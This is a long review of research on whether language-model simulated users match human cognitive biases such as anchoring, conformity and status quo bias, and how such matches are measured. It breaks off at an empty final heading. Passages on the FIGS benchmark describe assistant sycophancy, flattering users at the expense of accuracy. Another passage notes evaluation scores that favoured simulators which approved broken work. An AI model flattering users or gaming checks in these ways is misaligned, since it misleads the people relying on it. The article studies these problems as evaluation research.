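# Can language model simulators reproduce the real distribution of human cognitive biases?

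## Simulated users and what it means to match human bias

A simulated user is a language model that writes and decides as a person using an AI assistant would. Researchers and AI companies use simulated users to test assistants over whole conversations. Some of these tests examine how an assistant treats someone making a common human error of judgment, such as a buyer who fixates on the first price they heard or an employee who tells only their own side of a quarrel. The results apply to real users only to the extent that simulated users make these errors the way people do. This is hard to check because a simulator (the model, prompt and settings that produce the simulated users) can resemble people in one respect and differ greatly from them in another.

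### How a simulated user works

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly typical setup, with 806 tasks ranging from medical consultations to travel planning. Each simulated user has a private persona card that describes the person and what they want from the conversation. The simulator also receives only the facts this person would know about the case, and it never receives the reference answers or scoring rules. The assistant under test receives the public task and the dialogue, but not the card. The two take turns, with the simulator reading each of the assistant's replies before writing the next message or ending the conversation. Separate evaluators then score how well the assistant did the task, how well it met the needs the user had expressed, and whether the simulated user kept to its card and facts.

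That last score measures only how closely the simulated user matches its own card. A simulator can follow a card faithfully and still behave unlike any real person with those traits.

Simulator designs differ most in how they reveal the hidden facts. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulated user reveals a hidden fact only when the assistant's question matches it, and otherwise deflects. The simulator in *BayesBench* (2026) gets the full story of a personal conflict and tells it one aspect per turn in the style of a text message, with a setting that makes the simulated user neutral, conceding or defensive. Many prompts also include rules about conversational style. *PersonaForge* (2026) tells its simulator to keep messages short and ask one question at a time. Such rules counter a tendency that *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports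 from earlier research, in which models playing a user revert to the long, polite, cooperative turns of an assistant.

Alignment evaluations, which test whether an AI system behaves as intended, for example honestly and without exploiting the user's errors, also use simulated users. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests for sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The simulator receives a user profile, a texting style and a plan of the arguments and pressure available at each turn. It sends five messages, and the assistant replies to each. A judge model (a language model that grades transcripts) then rates the assistant from 1 to 4 for sycophancy and, separately, for how well it acknowledged the user's feelings. The 500 scenarios are fixed, but the wording of the messages varies because the simulator reacts to each reply.

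Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, give the usual reasons for simulating users: recruiting real people for every evaluation is expensive, and comparisons are hard to repeat. A person who has had a conversation with one assistant can't repeat it fresh with another, but a simulator can. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) keeps the simulator's model, prompts and settings identical for every assistant it tests, so that differences in the results come mainly from the assistants. Researchers can also simulate situations in which it would be difficult or unethical to place real people.

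### Two biases and a behaviour

*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) defines a cognitive bias as a systematic distortion in reasoning, judgment or decision-making. Because the distortion is systematic, it pushes most people the same way and doesn't cancel out over many people as random errors do.

Anchoring happens when a number a person has just seen pulls their estimate towards it, even if the number is not very informative. For example, a buyer who would have guessed that a used bicycle was worth $150 might guess $220 after seeing an asking price of $300. The usual measure is the anchoring index, which runs from 0, when the number has no effect, to 1, when the person adopts it as their estimate.

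*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes confirmation bias as being more open to information that fits what one already believes. Psychologists also use the term for seeking out such information. For example, someone convinced that coffee ruins their sleep remembers the bad nights after an espresso and forgets those without one.

Selective reporting means telling an assistant some relevant facts and leaving out others, usually those that count against one's own view or conduct. In a scenario from Pulipaka and colleagues, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help with a complaint. In one variant, the team lead also has workload records suggesting that the colleague was overloaded. If the team lead doesn't mention the records, the assistant has to judge the complaint without the evidence against it.

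Selective reporting can have several causes, and calling it a bias would obscure the differences between them. The team lead may want the complaint to succeed and omit the records on purpose. They may also have forgotten the records, or never have realised that workload is relevant to the question of intent. The first message looks the same in every case, but later replies may differ. If asked directly about workload, a forgetful user would probably mention the records, while a user withholding them on purpose might evade the question. A simulator instructed to withhold a fact reproduces the omission, but that instruction does not determine which of these users it is simulating.

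### Having a bias, acting it out, predicting it

A model can have a bias itself, act one out when prompted to, or predict that people will show one. Evidence about one of these is only weak evidence about the others.

To find out what bias a model has, researchers give it the task directly, with no persona. The answer depends heavily on the model and the test. *The Bias is in the Details* found behaviour consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of situations across 45 models. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put economic and financial experiments to several model families. As models became larger or more advanced, their answers grew more human-like in tasks about preferences, while in tasks about beliefs the advanced large models were often simply rational. By mid-2026, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, could report that the latest commercial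 models no longer made the old errors on the classic bias tests. Those models still averaged only 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive probability problems, against 0.96 on 50 textbook ones, and disguising well-known paradoxes cut their scores by more than 20%. Part of the apparent immunity therefore came from recognising the test. (The best model reached 0.84, and stronger ones have appeared since.)

Even when a model's own choices shift as people's do, its sensitivity to price and quality may not change in the expected way. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium product after cues that framed the purchase as a treat or as a routine errand. Every model picked the premium product more often after the treat cue, as people do. The treat cue should also make a buyer care less about price and more about quality. Among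 the models on which this could be measured, only 26% of model-cue combinations showed both changes.

How well a simulated user reproduces a human bias depends heavily on its instructions. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) tested whether models reproduce the way bias varies with the complexity of the preceding dialogue. Models told to act like humans mostly failed when the prompt did not mention cognitive biases, and came closer when it did. Naming the bias is useful for building a simulator, but it makes the results less convincing because the prompt has already supplied part of them. The wording of a persona also matters. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026) argues that a persona prompt calls up the associations that the training text holds for that description, so "difficulty reading charts" and "limited experience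 with data visualization" can produce different simulated users, even if both are meant to describe the same modest skill.

Predicting what someone else would do is a separate task from choosing in the role of a participant. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two tasks on 9,831 choices between gambles. The rational rule is to take the gamble with the higher expected value, and people's choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it was far too rational in both tasks. Its predictions of human choices correlated with the rule at 0.94, and the choices it made as a participant correlated at 0.90. Its predictions for monkeys were closer to the actual human choices than its predictions for humans were.

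GPT-4o is now an old model, but later work still finds a gap between predicting and acting. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked models what percentage of a group would pick each survey answer, and compared these estimates with the probabilities the same models gave each answer when responding as a member of the group. The two methods disagreed on the most likely answer for 37% of questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. The stated percentages were much closer to the real distribution of opinion, while the in-role answers were concentrated on one or two options. A model may therefore describe a population's biases quite well but act them out poorly, which matters because the assistant under test interacts with the user the model acts out.

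### Level, average effect, spread and sensitivity

A simulator can match human bias in at least four ways: level, average effect, spread and sensitivity. The level is how often or how strongly a behaviour occurs overall. The average effect is the mean change produced by an experimental condition, such as showing a high anchor instead of a low one. Spread is how much people differ from one another in the behaviour or the bias. Sensitivity is how much the behaviour changes when the situation changes, for instance when the assistant disagrees.

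In a hypothetical example, four people price the same used bicycle twice, some weeks apart. An assistant mentions $100 before one pricing and $300 before the other. In a later round, the assistant adds that it picked its figure at random.

| | Mean price after $100 | Mean price after $300 | Shift in each of the four | Mean shift when the figure is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $180 | $240 | $0, $20, $80, $140 | $20 |
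| Simulator A | $210 | $210 | $0, $0, $0, $0 | $0 |
| Simulator B | $180 | $240 | $60, $60, $60, $60 | $20 |
| Simulator C | $180 | $240 | $0, $20, $80, $140 | $60 |

All three simulators pass on level because everyone's price, averaged over both anchors, is $210. Simulator A shows no anchoring. Simulator B matches the average effect of $60 exactly, but it includes neither the person who ignores the anchor nor the person whose price shifts by $140, so an assistant that harms only very suggestible users would look safe when tested on it. Simulator C has the right mix of people but keeps its bias when real people would mostly drop theirs. A simulator that priced every bicycle $100 too high would fail on level but could still pass on everything else.

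The average effect and sensitivity are both calculated by subtracting the result in one condition from the result in another. For the average effect, the conditions differ in the factor that defines the bias, here the anchor, while for sensitivity they differ in the surrounding situation, which in a conversation is very often the assistant's behavior.

Realistic-looking answers are weak evidence that a simulator will correctly estimate the effect of an intervention. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used three small models to simulate the answers of 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The models' errors were 1.07 times those of two ordinary regression methods on individual answers, but 2.10 times on the average effects of the messages. Choosing the prompt that best fitted individual answers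 increased the error in the effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

Language models tend to miss the spread of human responses even when they reproduce an experiment's effect. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested models on nine published experiments in operations management and found that they reproduced most of the effects but not the distributions. In a stock-ordering task, for example, people's orders ranged widely while the models' clustered on a few values. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, a game in which players pick a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points, plus a bonus of 20 if their number is exactly one below their opponent's. Models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people chose numbers across the whole range, with a median of 17. *Distribution-First Population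 Simulation* (2026) found that simulated people still cluster on the model's typical answer even when each has a separate persona and is acted independently.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) provides the cleanest numbers on sensitivity to disagreement. It uses 1,777 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. In each, the assistant had either challenged or endorsed a position the user held. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator built on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, so it pushed back somewhat too often and did not react to disagreement. Claude Opus 5.5, tested on about 200 of the conversations, reacted to disagreement at least as strongly as people did but pushed back more than twice as often overall.

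The Luna simulator's pushback depended on whether the assistant was right. After challenges, Luna pushed back 21% of the time when a judge model rated the assistant's position correct and 49% when the judge rated it incorrect, compared with 19% and 24% for real users. Luna sometimes disputed the assistant's endorsement of the claim Luna was supposed to believe. This is a serious defect for simulating a person attached to a false belief. It is not fully settled whether Luna responds less than people do to disagreement itself, because language models did all the labelling and the result varied with the judge. With one alternative judge model the difference was in the same direction, and with another there was almost no difference.

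### Measuring the distance between two distributions

To compare whole distributions, and not just averages, researchers need a single number for how far apart they are. Two measures recur.

Total variation distance is the share of answers one would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. With p and q for the shares of people and of simulated users who give each answer k, it is

TV = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|,

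which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose four people price the bicycle at $100, $200, $200 and $300, and four simulated users all say $200. The shares are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 against 0, 1 and 0, so the distance is ½ × (0.25 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.5. Half the simulated answers would have to change. The averages are identical.

Wasserstein distance also measures how far the answers would have to move to match. For two equally long lists of numbers, it is the average gap between them once both are sorted and paired in order. Here the gaps are $100, $0, $0 and $100, so the distance is $50. If the simulated users had said $100, $200, $200 and $310, only the last answer would be off, giving a total variation of 0.25 and a Wasserstein distance of $2.50. If that last answer were $900 instead, total variation would still be 0.25, but the Wasserstein distance would be $150. Wasserstein distance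 therefore suits prices and other estimates, while total variation suits answers with no natural order.

Both numbers need a baseline, since two groups of real people also differ. Zhang and colleagues used the distance between human replications of the same experiment. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), the distance between a sample of real people and the full population shrank toward zero as the sample grew. The distance for simulated people shrank at first and then levelled off. Adding more simulated people removes sampling noise but not the mismatch with the real population.

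Distances between populations also don't depend on which persona gave which answers, so swapping the answers of a trusting persona and a suspicious one changes neither measure. Zhou and colleagues tested whether metrics miss this kind of error by deliberately breaking simulators in ten ways, such as giving the simulated user the wrong goal or telling it to approve broken work. Three existing sets of metrics each caught only five or six of the ten. The combined scores even favoured the simulated users that approved broken work.

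### How consistent people are with themselves

People sometimes answer the same question differently on different occasions, which limits how well any simulator can match a particular person. If someone chooses option A over option B 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, no forecast can be right more than 80% of the time. The person's own second answer is a worse predictor, matching the first only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

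Researchers therefore often divide a simulator's accuracy by the person's retest consistency. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites two such results for digital twins. A digital twin is a simulated user that represents one real person and draws on that person's earlier answers. Twins of about 1,000 people reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people did when asked again two weeks later, and another project reached 88% on behavioural-economics experiments.

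These percentages can exceed 100%, though they are easily misread as shares of the best possible score. In the example above, a twin that always answers A is right 80% of the time, or 118% of the person's own 68%. It scores higher because it leaves out the person's variation. A group of such twins would be unanimous, whereas the real group would split 80 to 20. A simulator can therefore easily predict individuals accurately while failing to reproduce the spread of human answers.

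For a bias score, the limit is a maximum correlation. If people's anchoring scores correlate at 0.5 between two sessions, even a perfect measure of each person's lasting tendency would correlate at only about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with their score in one session. Retesting a bias is also awkward because a participant who remembers the first anchor is no longer naive.

This problem mostly doesn't affect group averages, because individual inconsistency cancels out over a large sample. Retest noise can explain why a simulator fails to predict what one person did on one day, but it is a poor explanation for getting the average effect wrong across thousands of people.

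## Anchoring: numerical estimates by people and by models

Anchoring is a good first test for simulated users because psychologists have studied it for half a century and measure it with an index that researchers can calculate the same way for a language model. Most of the evidence below comes from models that answered directly or with a one-line persona, so it applies only indirectly to full simulated users.

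### The experiment and the index

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known anchoring experiment in 1974. A wheel of fortune stopped at 10 for some participants and at 65 for others. The participants judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who got 10 and 45% among those who got 65, even though they could see that the number came from a wheel.

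In 1995 Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman turned this into a general procedure. One group estimates a set of quantities without any anchor, and the 15th and 85th percentiles of its estimates become the low and high anchors. Other participants compare one of these anchors with the true value before giving their own estimate. The anchoring index is

AI = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

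For the United Nations question, this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. The anchors were 55 points apart, and they moved the estimates 20 points apart.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) puts the typical human anchoring index between 0.3 and 0.6. A more exact figure would mean little because the experiments differ so much. *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) pools 88,914 estimates from 21,359 people in 96 studies, covering 412 questions. Some of these studies used openly random anchors, and others used relevant ones, such as another participant's guess. Some asked for an explicit comparison with the anchor, and a few paid participants for accuracy.

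The basic anchoring effect is well supported. Random numbers produce it, experts show it, and Röseler and colleagues found no difference in its size between published and unpublished studies, or between preregistered and other studies. Findings about what strengthens or weakens anchoring are much less reliable. Several have failed to replicate, and it is still uncertain whether a number has any effect when people see it without comparing it with anything. The human data are therefore a weaker baseline for how anchoring varies with conditions than for its average size.

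### How much people differ

The index describes a group, since each person usually sees only one anchor per question. Researchers can score individuals by measuring how far each estimate has moved from the anchor towards the true value. If the true value is 5 and the anchor is 6, someone who answers 5.1 has moved 90% of the way, and someone who answers 5.6 has moved 40%.

Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, calculated several scores of this kind for 9,825 people in 41 studies. Staying close to the anchor on one question barely predicted doing so on others, with an average correlation between questions of about 0.14. The standard formula for test length (Spearman–Brown) implies that two six-question anchoring tests would then correlate at about 0.49, and that each test would need about 25 questions to reach 0.8.

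People who see the same anchor give different estimates, but there is no good evidence that these differences come from a lasting personal trait. A simulator that gave each persona a fixed degree of suggestibility would add a pattern that the human data don't support.

Advice-taking experiments are an exception. People write down their own estimate, see someone else's number, and then revise. How far a person moves towards the advice is fairly consistent across questions. Röseler and colleagues left these experiments out because the person's first estimate acts as a second anchor. But a user who already has a price in mind when the assistant suggests another is in much the same position, so stable differences between people may matter more in conversations with assistants than in the classic anchoring experiments.

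### Familiar facts and invented quantities

Training data contain the classic psychology experiments and their results, so a model that behaves like the participants may be repeating what it has read. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, September 2026) tried to separate this repetition from human-like behavior that doesn't depend on it. It ran several classic experiments with both textbook content and invented content of the same structure. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. The model had either no persona or a one-sentence persona describing it as warm and cooperative or as skeptical and comfortable disagreeing with others.

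Bose ran the anchoring experiment on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On general-knowledge questions, the median index was 0.000 in all six combinations of persona and naming, because the model gave the answer it had learned regardless of the anchor. On questions about invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the anchor. The study's human baseline is about 0.49, and no condition came close to it.

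Naming the experiment made little difference. It raised the index for invented quantities from 0.951 to 1.010 when the model had no persona, and it did not change the index for familiar quantities. The personas also had little effect. When the experiment was not named, the index was 0.901 for the skeptical persona and 0.955 for the cooperative one.

A simple formula helps to explain the jump from 0 to 1. Suppose that an estimate is a blend of one's own guess and the anchor:

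estimate = (1 − w) × own guess + w × anchor.

If respondents' own guesses are the same under both anchors, they cancel out when one median is subtracted from the other, and the anchoring index equals w, the weight on the anchor. A model that knows the answer puts no weight on the anchor, while a model asked about an invented quantity has no guess of its own, so w is close to 1. People usually have partial knowledge. Someone who can't say what share of United Nations members are African may still know that Africa has several dozen countries, and will answer somewhere between a rough estimate based on that and the anchor. Bose argues that the model lacks this partial knowledge, but the study did not include questions of graded difficulty, so it is still unknown how gpt-oss-120B behaves when it partly knows an answer.

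How strongly a model favours its current answer probably explains its resistance to anchors better than its knowledge does. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence followed anchors even when their own answers were accurate.

An average over many questions can easily hide this all-or-nothing pattern. If 52% of the questions in a test concerned invented quantities with an index of 0.95, and the rest concerned familiar facts with an index of 0, the mean would be 0.49. The simulator would match the human average exactly, yet it would not behave like people on a single question. (A two-peaked pattern like this can also distort an estimate of risk.)

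This is a problem for anyone simulating users. A persona may describe a buyer who knows nothing about bicycles, but the model playing that buyer was trained on text containing many bicycle prices, so it would probably resist an anchor that a real novice would follow. If the test scenario involves a made-up product, the same simulated buyer might accept whatever figure the assistant mentions first.

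### Whether following the anchor is a mistake

On an invented quantity, the anchor is the only information in the prompt, and using it may be perfectly sensible. Bose gives this reading equal weight with the idea that the model is biased. In the blend above, a careful estimator would weight each number by its reliability:

w = r_anchor / (r_anchor + r_guess),

where r is the reliability of each number (one divided by its variance). With no knowledge at all, r_guess is zero, and even a slightly informative anchor should get the full weight. If a question asks whether an unfamiliar commodity costs more or less than $400, it is reasonable to suppose that $400 is not absurd.

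But this defence doesn't cover a number that comes from spinning a wheel. That number has zero reliability, so it deserves no weight as long as the estimator knows anything at all. Whether a high anchoring index is an error therefore depends on where the anchor seems to come from.

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models 50 factual questions with anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. The prompts attributed the same anchors either to a random number generator or to a reliable reference source. When the anchor was described as random, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, still had an anchoring index of about 0.95, which is very hard to defend as rational. The index was 0.039 for gpt-oss-120B and also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

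Jhang's result for gpt-oss-120B gives some support to the view that the model's behaviour on invented quantities is rational. It appears to ignore numbers that are openly random and to use numbers that might be informative. Jhang's test for whether models already knew the answers flagged GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash but not gpt-oss-120B, so gpt-oss-120B's low index is probably not due only to knowing the facts. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and prompts, and Jhang calculated the index on a logarithmic scale.

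According to Jhang, the AnchorBench benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues (2026) similarly separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across different prompt pathways.

A simulator has to do what people do, whether or not that is rational. The evidence on invented quantities is incomplete because the human figure of 0.49 comes from other research, which didn't ask people the same invented questions. People who know nothing about a commodity might also repeat the anchor. The evidence of a mismatch is stronger for general-knowledge questions, where people anchor substantially and the model didn't anchor at all.

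### Memorised experiments

Some of the other effects Bose tested changed completely when the prompt named the experiment. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B without a persona.

| Effect | Textbook content, unnamed | Textbook content, named | Invented content, unnamed | Invented content, named | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity (share of wrong answers) | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% | about 37% |
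| Anchoring (index) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 1.010 | about 0.49 |
| Framing (difference in choices) | 0.020 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.787 | about 0.50 |
| Sunk cost (difference in choices) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | about 0.35 |

The conformity test follows Solomon Asch's experiments, in which several actors gave the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line and about a third of real participants then went along with them. In the model version, five scripted agents gave the wrong answer first. gpt-oss-120B ignored them unless the prompt labeled the test a replication of the Asch experiment, and then it conformed more than twice as often as people do. When it conformed, it stated the correct answer and then overrode it, so it probably didn't just misjudge the lines. On an invented task, matching strings of symbols, it conformed 39.2% of the time with the label, close to the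 human rate of 37%, but the effect disappeared entirely without the label.

Two Llama models conformed on close to 0% of trials, even when the prompt named the experiment. Adding the cooperative persona changed this for the larger one, Llama 3.3 70B, which then conformed on 46.2% of trials with the textbook lines but only 3.8% with the invented symbols. A researcher who had run only the textbook version would have reported a successful replication. The obvious explanation is that the model recalled the famous experiment, although differences in difficulty between the two tasks may account for part of the drop. gpt-oss-120B's conformity fell only from 96.7% to 85.8% when the symbols replaced the lines.

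The framing effect is the difference in how often the model chooses a sure option when the outcomes are described as gains and when they are described as losses. This effect also appeared only with the label, but it was larger on invented content than on the textbook scenario. If the model were only recalling the published result, the textbook scenario should have produced the larger effect. The model may instead have learned what result a framing experiment is supposed to produce and reproduced that result on new material. This evidence is only suggestive, because each version used a single scenario. Bose also hasn't yet tested the model with the wrong label, which would show whether the label alone causes the behaviour.

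No condition produced a meaningful sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. A fifth experiment tested favouritism towards one's own group. The model declined between 10% and 24% of the allocation tasks without a persona, and fewer than 5% with either persona. Comparing the remaining answers across conditions would be risky because refusals filtered the samples differently.

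These results add to the problem noted earlier with prompts that name the bias. A simulator that shows human-like conformity or framing after such a prompt may be performing an experiment it has read about, and real conversations with an assistant don't name the bias. Naming the bias had almost no effect on anchoring. Memorisation matters there mainly because a model that knows the answer shows no anchoring. Textbook material can therefore exaggerate a model's similarity to people on conformity and understate it on anchoring.

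### How much depends on the set-up

Anchoring usually shifts models' estimates in the same direction as people's. An early study, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024), compared the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o after high and low hints. The difference had the expected sign in 151 of 162 comparisons, but this doesn't show whether the size of the effect matches that in people.

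Vaccaro measured how much the size of the anchoring effect depends on choices that any researcher has to make. The demonstration combined nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families with three system prompt conditions (a human-like persona, an incentive or no prompt), three distances between the anchor and the answer, and three ways of delivering the anchor (in a comparison question, embedded in the text or mentioned incidentally). Vaccaro tested each combination on five questions and analysed the results with and without outliers. That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications, each with its own anchoring index.

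The indices ranged from below 0, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Depending on which defensible specifications they picked from this set, a researcher could report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. Vaccaro presents this as an illustration and takes no position on whether anchoring in language models is real. Some of the extreme values may be noise, since each specification covers only one question, but the range is wide enough to cast doubt on any single index reported for language models in general.

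The answer format also affects the index. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the index for random anchors fell from 0.946 to 0.338 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.039 to 0.197 in gpt-oss-120B.

People who build simulators face the same choices and can try hundreds of prompts with little effort. If they adjust the prompt until the index falls between 0.3 and 0.6, the match is very weak evidence of how the simulator will behave on new questions. Vaccaro recommends that researchers preregister their studies, publicly committing to the models, prompts and analysis before collecting data, and disclose how many versions they tried beforehand.

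Two studies from 2025 show how much the method affects the comparison with people. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, used DeepSeek-R1 to help write 60 questions for the standard two-step procedure and asked each of them 100 times per anchor. The average index across 11 models ran from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for Llama-3.2-1B, against a human range that the study gives as 0.4 to 0.6. This looks like a rather good match, but several choices in the method affect it:

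- The study selected questions that were unfamiliar to models, which keeps the index away from zero.
- It used the absolute value of each index. A model with indices of +0.3 and −0.3 on two questions would average 0.3, although it showed no consistent anchoring.
- It capped each index at 1 and dropped the highest and lowest 15% of answers.

The averages may also hide the all-or-nothing pattern. The study counted a question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index exceeded 0.4. GPT-4o had an average index of 0.34, with 37% of questions anchored. The figures were 0.48 and 48% for GPT-4o-mini, and 0.28 and 32% for DeepSeek-R1. The average index is close to the share of anchored questions for each model, as it would be if most questions had an index near either 0 or 1. A more even distribution could produce the same figures, so settling this would require the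 indices for individual questions.

The same study also tested 40 questions preceded by an irrelevant number, such as the result of a slot machine. These numbers affected the answers to 67.5% of questions for Llama-3.2-1B but only 5% for Qwen3-235B in its thinking mode.

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) measured the probability that each model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%, instead of sampling answers. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across six models was 7.17 points, compared with 20 points in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. As a fraction of the 55 points between the anchors, the shift was 0.13 for the models and 0.36 for people. The study excluded the original question about African countries from this comparison because the models might have memorised it, so the human figure comes from one question and the model figure from five others. The models,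 which included GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, were also small and old.

The study's second part examined how much the anchor contributed to these probabilities. It removed parts of the prompt in all 16 possible combinations and averaged the change from adding the anchor (this average is called the Banzhaf value). Larger shifts in the estimates did not reliably come with larger contributions from the anchor. In GPT-Neo-125M, the estimates often rose with the anchor while the anchor's measured contribution fell. The method measures the influence of parts of the input, not the model's internal workings, but this mismatch is a reason not to infer a human-like process just because a model's estimates shift as people's do.

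### Which of the four matches succeed

Models come closest to matching people on the average effect, but the match is only partial. Their estimates usually move toward the anchor, and their mean index can fall within the human range on obscure questions. Anchoring seems to work in the same direction in conversation. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations in which the seller was instructed to use anchoring, and found that it influenced the models. Reasoning models were less affected, as Jhang notes. Newer models tend to know more and reason more, so their anchoring may well shrink further below the human level unless a simulator's designers restore it.

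Models probably don't reproduce people's actual estimates of familiar quantities, because a model that gives the true value regardless of the anchor will be more accurate than most of the people it is supposed to represent. For obscure quantities there is little evidence either way, because these studies mostly compare how far anchors shift the estimates, not the estimates themselves.

In the cases researchers have examined, models clearly fail to reproduce the spread of human answers. In a pricing experiment, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* found an anchoring index of 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5, while every other model gave the same answer on each run, with a standard deviation of 0. Simulating a hundred buyers with one of those other models therefore adds no information beyond the first. Bose found the same problem when testing whether models overestimate how many others share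 their preferences. The simulated population consisted of repeated samples from one model, and these agreed so closely that the result was the reverse of the human effect.

Personas don't necessarily fix this. In another of Bose's experiments, a scripted agent either did the model a favour or didn't, then made a burdensome request. The cooperative persona agreed every time and the skeptical one almost never did, with or without the favour. The personas produced differences between simulated people but removed the effect the experiment was meant to measure. Individual people barely show a stable level of susceptibility to anchoring, so a strong persona could easily create more consistent differences than exist between real people.

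Sensitivity also looks poor, although direct comparisons with people are scarce. The anchoring index of gpt-oss-120B is 0 for familiar quantities and about 1 for invented ones, while people with partial knowledge fall in between. Some models also seem to ignore arbitrary numbers more than people do. gpt-oss-120B had an index of 0.04 for numbers from a random generator, compared with 0.36 for Tversky and Kahneman's participants, who saw numbers from a wheel. The questions and scales differ, but a simulated user built on such a model would probably ignore an irrelevant number that would influence a real person.

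## Status quo bias in a chatbot conversation, and the record on average effects

Status quo bias is the tendency to prefer an option because it is already in place. In tests of this bias, people and simulated users faced the same decisions after the same chatbot conversations. This is a much closer comparison than in many anchoring studies, which compare models with people who answered different questions in a different setting.

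### Three decisions inside a conversation

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, analysed the choices of 1,100 people. Each person made one of three decisions adapted from a 1988 study by William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser. Some divided a safety budget between cars and highways, either 60/40 or 50/50. Others chose whether to invest an inheritance in a moderate-risk or a high-risk company. The rest chose between teaching jobs at College A, which was prestigious but offered only a fair chance of tenure, and College B, which had low prestige but offered a good chance of tenure. A neutral version had no status quo, while the other versions made one option the status quo, for example by telling participants that they already worked at College A.

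Before the decision, the chatbot talked with people about an unrelated topic. In the simple version, it asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person liked pop music. In the complex version, it gave people tasks such as comparing four musicians, with later ones described by reference to earlier ones, and remembering the details of the fourth. People rated the complex version as much more demanding and took longer to reply.

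The table shows how often people chose one option from each pair, after the simple conversation and then after the complex one. The last two columns give effect sizes as Cohen's h, a standard measure of the gap between two shares:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

It is 0 when the shares are equal and 3.14 when one is 0% and the other 100%. By convention, 0.8 is large.

| Option | Chosen when already in place | Chosen when neither was | Chosen when the other was | Published h | Status quo effect (h) from the counts |
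|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of budget to car safety | 51% / 47% | 23% / 20% | 14% / 16% | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.83 / 0.71 |
| Moderate-risk company | 74% / 80% | 73% / 74% | 22% / 21% | 0.09 / 0.04 | 1.09 / 1.26 |
| College A | 70% / 71% | 55% / 57% | 53% / 57% | 0.47 / 0.59 | 0.35 / 0.30 |

The two effect columns differ because they are based on different comparisons. Let p be the share who choose A when A is in place, and q the share who choose A when B is in place. Status quo bias makes p larger than q. The published values match a comparison of p with 1 − q, the share who keep B when B is in place, which shows whether one option is more popular than the other. If 80% of people chose A whatever was in place, nobody would have status quo bias, but comparing 80% with 20% would give a large effect. The effect would be zero if everyone always kept what they had, because both shares would be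 100%.

By Pilli and Nallur's own counts, the investment decision showed the most status quo bias, although they conclude that it showed none. In that decision, 74% chose the moderate-risk company when they already held it, against 22% when they held the other one. The data do support their conclusion that mental load left status quo bias unchanged, since the changes in the last column are small, go in both directions and are well within sampling error.

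### What the agents reproduced

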